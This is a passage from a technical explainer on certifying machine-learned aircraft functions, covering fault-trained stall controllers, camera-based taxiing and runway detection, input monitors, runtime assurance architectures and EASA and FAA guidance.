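Training with faults clearly helped against steadily changing errors, which the version trained without faults could not handle at all. With a working vane, the version trained with faults left the stall much more slowly, but it lost about the same height as the other version and returned to within 200 feet of the original height in 82 per cent of runs, against 32 per cent for the other.

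The fault-trained controller did almost equally well in every row, which suggests that it had learned to make little use of the vane. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion conclude that it could infer the aircraft's state from other inputs. That is useful if those inputs are correct, but the test altered only the angle of attack. Ice, or a bad vane on a 737, can corrupt the airspeed too, and a controller that has learned to make little use of one sensor may depend more on the others.

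The test used the same kind of false angles as training, with the same limit of 10 degrees. The errors on Lion Air 610, Qantas 72 and Ethiopian 302 were about 21, 48 and 59 degrees. A range check catches larger errors more easily, but a network may respond unpredictably to values beyond its training range. The frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 were within the limit, but the experiment did not test a frozen vane.

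Koopman and Zammit-Mangion tested one condition that was missing from training, a shift of 50 inches in the aircraft's centre of gravity. With a working vane, the fault-trained controller reached the target speed in every run at 20,000 feet but in only 47 per cent of runs at 32,000 feet.

An older result looks more encouraging, but it covers only ordinary sensor imperfections. The controller in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) had trained only with perfect sensors, yet it kept a simulated Cessna Citation stable in gusts when its readings included noise and bias taken from a real aircraft's working sensors. The type of error mattered in the A320 experiments, where the controller trained without faults usually reached its target speed with random errors, although its commands became erratic, but never did so when the error kept growing.

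A broken actuator is easier to identify than a frozen vane, where most of the problem is finding out that the reading is wrong. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers ailerons and rudders stuck in one position, and its controller receives a description of the fault. An aircraft can obtain that description by comparing the commanded position with the measured one.

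### What injected faults can show

Adding a fault to recorded flight data tests whether a detector can identify it, but the recorded flight does not change in response. On Lufthansa 1829, the false reading made the computers lower the nose, which changed the speed and the true angle of attack, and therefore the size of the error. A closed-loop simulation, in which the controller's commands move the aircraft, can reproduce this feedback. It can also put two controllers through the same stall, which would be impractical and dangerous in flight.

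A failure in such a simulation is good evidence of a weakness if the simulated aircraft behaves realistically, but a success is harder to interpret. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion stopped each training run when the angle of attack passed 30 degrees because their simulator did not model anything beyond that. Air France 447 exceeded 40 degrees, so its deep stall was outside the range covered by their controller's training.

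These experiments also can't show how often a system would fail in service, because researchers decide how often faults occur. Using real recordings only partly solves this problem. Lima Lopes and colleagues note that airline data often have gaps and low sampling rates and do not cover the extremes of flight. Flight tests cover those extremes, but with few aircraft, routes and weather conditions. Faults added to either kind of data may not resemble the output of a sensor that is actually failing.

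### TaxiNet: steering by a camera

TaxiNet is a network that Boeing developed for an experimental system to steer an aircraft along the centreline while taxiing. From a picture taken by a camera on the right wing, it estimates the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. *SAVER* (2024) gives a simple steering rule that uses these estimates:

steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

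When the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, the controller commands about 8 degrees of steering back towards the line. But the controller relies on the network's estimate of where the line is. If dim light shifts every distance estimate by 2 metres, the aircraft settles 2 metres to one side of the centreline while the controller receives a distance of zero.

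*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how a Berkeley team used a flight simulator to test the system against Boeing's main requirement, which was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The team varied the time of day and used six types of cloud cover. Boeing did not initially tell the team which images it had used for training, so the testers could not limit themselves to conditions the network had been trained on. This made the test a sound way to look for unknown weaknesses.

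Camera noise can cause failures too. In *SAVER*, a simulated aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and taxied 100 metres with random noise added to every pixel. The analysis found that its probability of getting within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90 per cent.

Averages over all conditions can hide such failures. Suppose a network is right on 99 per cent of bright images and 80 per cent of dark ones. If 95 per cent of the test images are bright, its overall accuracy is 98 per cent. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore splits Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and models TaxiNet's errors separately for each.

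A runtime monitor could stop the aircraft when the images change. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) tests such a monitor in simulation by changing day to night or misaligning the camera, either of which consistently made TaxiNet's steering fail. The monitor raised an alarm after an average of 13 to 17 time steps for nightfall and 19 to 25 for the camera, and gave no false alarms in runs without a change. At one second per step and a taxi speed of 5 metres per second, the aircraft would travel 65 to 125 metres before the alarm.

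*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a guard that aborts after a set number of failed checks in a row. This number works like a sensor's confirmation time, with the same trade-off. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) also covers what happens after the alarm. Its network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings and tested in conditions that included darkness and bad weather. The controller calculated a fallback path alongside the normal one, so a fallback was ready when the camera became unreliable.

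### Finding a runway at night

A landing system has to find the runway before it can work out the aircraft's position. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues trained a detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025). They tested it at eight other airports using average precision, a score out of 100 for finding runways and outlining them accurately. The detector scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night.

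Adding 10,000 flight-simulator images to the training data, half of them night scenes, raised the night score to about 43. This was a large improvement but still well below the daytime scores, which rose to about 67 with the best training methods. The added images also covered 180 more airports, and the researchers give no night score for a detector trained with only the daytime half of them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the night scenes and how much from the extra runways.

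The value of simulated images also varies between experiments. Chigot and colleagues found that a detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did slightly better on real daytime photographs than one trained on real images. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained a different detector only on X-Plane images, and it did poorly on images from four other simulators and map services. The results are not directly comparable, because Chigot and colleagues had only a small, repetitive set of real images and their detector had previously trained on ordinary photographs. Bougacha and colleagues also did not use real photographs in their test.

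Mixing image sources worked best in *LARD 2.0*, which contains about 110,000 images. Training on images from slightly outside the intended operating conditions also improved detection near the limits of those conditions. A detector trained only on runways within its stated approach limits found 4,632 of 8,178 runways just outside them, while one trained on both groups found 7,808. But the dataset includes only ideal weather, so these results do not cover fog, rain or a dirty lens.

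*Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) uses images of real approaches in varied weather, by day and night. Its 6,730 training images come from 95 airports and its test images from 10 others, so a network can't succeed by memorizing particular runways. The test set has only 683 images, from 38 approaches. The researchers added blur and shadows to some training images, so a later test with artificial blur or shadows would partly repeat faults the network had already seen in training.

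### Monitors for corrupted runway images

Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector only on clean images, so the blur, fog and noise in their tests were new to it. Their published results make it possible to compare how often the image-statistics monitor rejected wrong answers and correct ones:

| Images | Network wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
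| Clean | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Mild defocus | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Severe frosted-glass blur | 41% | 70% | 73% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |

In every row the two rejection rates are close, so within each condition the monitor did little better than random rejection. Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection of corrupted images acceptable because such images are rare. That is reasonable for severe noise, where most answers are wrong, but in severe fog the network was still right on 71 per cent of images and the monitor rejected nearly all of them.

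The monitor inside the network did better on clean images, where it rejected 20 per cent of wrong answers and 8 per cent of correct ones. With severe noise, it did worse than chance, rejecting 6 per cent of wrong answers and 46 per cent of correct ones, possibly because it examines only the network's runway detections and has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway completely.

Runway geometry provides a different way to check a vision model's output. The four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so a misplaced corner can produce a set of points that fits no possible camera position or orientation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a consistency test from satellite navigation to reject such outputs.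 The paper's network also estimates each point's uncertainty, so the test can allow larger errors where the image is unclear.

A small error may still pass the consistency test, so *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates a limit on how far an undetected fault could shift the estimated position. The system compares this limit with the largest error that is safe for landing. But the test cannot catch corners that are all wrong in a consistent way. If the network marks the four corners of a neighbouring runway, for example, they fit together perfectly. According to Bougacha and colleagues, 80 per cent of commercial traffic is at airports with more than one runway, so a landing system needs another source to confirm that it has found the right one.

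## What certification guidance asks of learned functions

A learned function on an airliner has to meet the same safety rules as any other equipment, including the limits on how often each class of failure may occur. Regulators and industry committees are still working out what evidence would show that it does. Five documents matter most, and in early December 2026 none of them was a binding rule:

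- EASA's concept paper on machine learning is the most detailed. According to EASA (2026), Issue 2 came out in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026. Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.
- EASA's rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as a general set of specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to each area of aviation, as Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes that work as still under way in September 2026.
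- ARP6983/ED-324 is a joint standard from two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. A draft went out for comment with EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.
- The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing methods, and the FAA intends to keep updating it.
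- ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM International published it in 2017 for drones and widened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It is a voluntary standard, so a manufacturer still needs a regulator to accept it for a given project.

### Defining the operating conditions

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned part. The manufacturer has to list the ODD's parameters and trace them to the system's operational domain. One parameter's range may depend on another's value, which would rule out combinations such as Mach zero at 15,000 feet. For a camera, the parameters can include brightness, contrast and blur.

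EASA also wants evidence that the ODD has no untested gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each, which becomes hard as the number of parameters grows. Nine parameters with ten intervals each give a billion boxes, and a hundred hours of flight recordings at 25 samples a second would fill fewer than 1 per cent of them. Somebody also has to show which of the empty boxes describe impossible states, as many of them do.

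### Monitoring the inputs

EASA expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". It should also monitor the outputs and the model's confidence in them, and record all the monitoring results. Those records could provide a count of the bad inputs that a check caught, which airline service data mostly lack.

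The concept paper lists sensor failure as one reason why inputs may fall outside the operational design domain (ODD). EASA expects some combination of three measures: detecting when this happens, continuing to deliver the intended behaviour outside the ODD, and keeping the aircraft safe when conditions fall outside even the system's wider domain. In that last case the function cannot work as intended, so the crew need an alert and a procedure.

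For simple numerical inputs, EASA says that monitoring the boundaries of the operational design domain "could be a relatively simple task". For images, it suggests an out-of-distribution detector. A boundary monitor built exactly as EASA describes would catch a vane that reads 50.6 degrees but miss one frozen at 4 degrees, because that reading stays inside the boundaries. EASA lists such inliers among the data that developers should find and remove during training. The conventional safety assessment still has to cover a vane that freezes in flight.

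ED-324 may deal with inliers more directly. Fateh Kaakai, whose team recommended checking a model's inputs against dissimilar sources, co-chairs the committee writing it.

### Which functions may be learned

Engineers assign each piece of software and hardware a design assurance level, from A to E, according to how severe the effects of its failure could be. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor ones. EASA will at first accept learned parts only if they contain no level A or B items, because it has little experience with its own guidance and lacks accepted methods for meeting some objectives at the highest levels.

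EASA's limit is only as reliable as the severity rating it is based on. Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation as "major", which corresponds to level C. A learned version of MCAS with the same rating would have stayed within the limit.

The FAA proposes to start lower still, with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and work upwards. It distinguishes learned AI, which engineers train beforehand and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. For learned AI, it expects the existing regulations to be adequate, since they require any system to perform its intended function and keep the risk from failures acceptable. It does not consider the existing software guidance adequate, because that guidance relies on tracing each piece of a design to a requirement, which nobody can do for the thousands of weights in a neural network.

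Learned parts also complicate failure analysis. Engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and work out the effects of each, but the FAA warns that a learned part's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It suggests extensive stress tests of the part, with further failure tests of the system and the whole aircraft. The developer also has to consider the full range of operating conditions over the product's life, which amounts to defining an operational design domain (ODD).

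For now, the FAA settles the details with each company in project-specific issue papers. This suits a field with so little experience, but the next manufacturer has little idea what evidence will be enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

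### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance accepts that engineers may never fully verify a learned function and limits what it can do. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out. It works as follows:

1. The complex function, such as a learned controller, calculates a command.
2. A monitor checks the aircraft's state, and often the command too, against a safety limit. Some monitors calculate every state the aircraft could reach in the next few seconds.
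3. If the aircraft is about to break the limit, a switch disconnects the complex function.
4. A simpler backup controller, which has been calculating its own commands all along, takes over.

The limit has to leave the backup enough room to recover. If the backup can only prevent stalls, the monitor has to switch to it before the aircraft stalls. The backup can perform worse than the complex function, as long as it is safe. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws to keep it within the older aircraft's limits.

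EASA's concept paper includes a version of this idea, called "safety risk mitigation". A monitor checks the learned component's output, and if necessary the system disables that component and switches to a conventional backup. EASA allows this to make up for incomplete evidence about how the model learned or why it produces its outputs, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

The fallback may have several layers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses hazards in a system in which a runtime assurance module filters a neural network's commands. A second monitor compares position reports with preset limits and can give control to a safety pilot, who can also take over at any time. If the position reports are wrong, that monitor may not react, but a pilot who can see outside might still react.

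### When the monitor reads the same frozen vanes

Suppose a learned function controls the pitch and thrust of the 200-tonne airliner from earlier sections, which is flying level at 219 knots with an angle of attack of 4.2 degrees. A monitor switches to a backup if the angle passes 10 degrees, and the wing stalls at 14 degrees. The function and the monitor use the same vanes, which freeze at a reading of 4.2 degrees. The function then sets too little thrust, and the aircraft loses one knot per second while holding its height.

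| Time | Speed | True angle of attack | Angle the monitor receives | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 219 knots | 4.2° | 4.2° | The vanes freeze |
| 36 seconds | 183 knots | 7.2° | 4.2° | Nothing |
| 57 seconds | 162 knots | 10.0° | 4.2° | The switch should fire but does not |
| 78 seconds | 141 knots | 14.1° | 4.2° | The aircraft stalls |

The monitor's software works correctly. Engineers could prove that it always switches when its input exceeds 10 degrees, but the input never exceeds that threshold.

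A monitor that also used the lift equation, with a threshold of 3 degrees, would raise an alarm after about 36 seconds, leaving 42 seconds before the stall, provided the airspeed is right. The backup must then be able to fly without the vanes, as Airbus's alternate law can, because a backup that relied on the same 4.2-degree reading would achieve little.

As with redundant sensors, a shared cause of failure can account for most of the overall risk. If the learned function gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and 1 per cent of those commands come from a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, one gets past the monitor about every 100,000 hours, however good the monitor's software is.

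Airliners have already had this kind of failure without any learned software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that the complex controller can be a human pilot. In that case, the A320's stall protection serves as the monitor and backup. Frozen vanes disabled it on XL Airways 888T and triggered it wrongly on Lufthansa 1829.

EASA notes that the safety assessment may have to require the mitigation to be independent of the learned part. That independence has to extend to the sensors. The FAA's existing rule on single failures is stricter where the result could be catastrophic.

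### Can a verified monitor make an unverified model acceptable?

Supporters of runtime assurance argue that checking a command is often much easier than choosing a good one. A short program, called a monitor, can test whether two aircraft will stay far enough apart, even if the controller that steers them has millions of weights. Engineers can then focus their verification on the monitor. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a learned controller keeps its authority only while the monitor's checks can justify it.

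Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further by using runtime checks instead of verifying the backup controller in advance. They proved that the design is safe and applied it to simulated groups of F-16s, where it prevented collisions even though the neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The result is strong for bad commands but does not settle what happens with bad measurements, because checking separation requires knowing where the aircraft are.

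Sceptics reply that the monitor still has to solve the hard part of the problem. *Certified Control* says a monitor can be trusted only if it is properly isolated and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. For a camera, such a check may be as difficult as the original task. A program that could always tell from a picture whether a network had found the right runway could find the runway itself. Dario and colleagues tried three monitors on a runway detector, and together the monitors missed about half of its errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found that no single certification method was sufficient at every level of criticality and that runtime monitoring met only some of the objectives.

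The supporters' case is convincing for a learned controller if the monitor can measure the dangerous quantity with sensors the controller does not use, or can at least check shared sensors by other means. Their case is much weaker for a learned function that interprets images, unless another source, such as inertial data, can confirm the result. Formal verification of the monitor matters for both functions but cannot make up for a lack of independent measurements.

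### What regulators have approved so far

EASA and the FAA do not appear to have approved a learned function that directly controls a passenger aircraft. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still described AI assistance for aircrew as "already being explored".

The collision-avoidance standard ACAS X comes closest. The older system used rules that engineers built around particular scenarios, and the FAA explains that ACAS X replaces them with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The models are fixed before flight, so ACAS X is learned AI in the FAA's terms. It uses other aircraft's positions to advise the crew to climb or descend. It can check a broadcast position by interrogating the sending aircraft's transponder and measuring the range from the reply. This physical check does not depend on the learned part.

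Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA's first approvals were likely to be for runway-overrun alerting, followed by traffic detection. An overrun alert is a sensible place to start because the crew still decide whether to abandon the landing, and because the alert can work from a few numbers, such as speed, height and distance along the runway, which makes range checks and comparisons between sensors practical. But if the position comes from satellite navigation, spoofing could corrupt it.

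Visual traffic detection is harder because its input is an image. *CoDANN II*, a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops such systems, covers out-of-distribution detection, runtime monitoring and conventional tracking for this use. Tracking can help because a real aircraft moves smoothly from one image to the next, while many false detections do not. It helps less with an aircraft the network never detects.

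EASA's concept paper also applies its guidance to a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. These examples partially demonstrate how a manufacturer might meet the objectives, but they are not approvals of either system.
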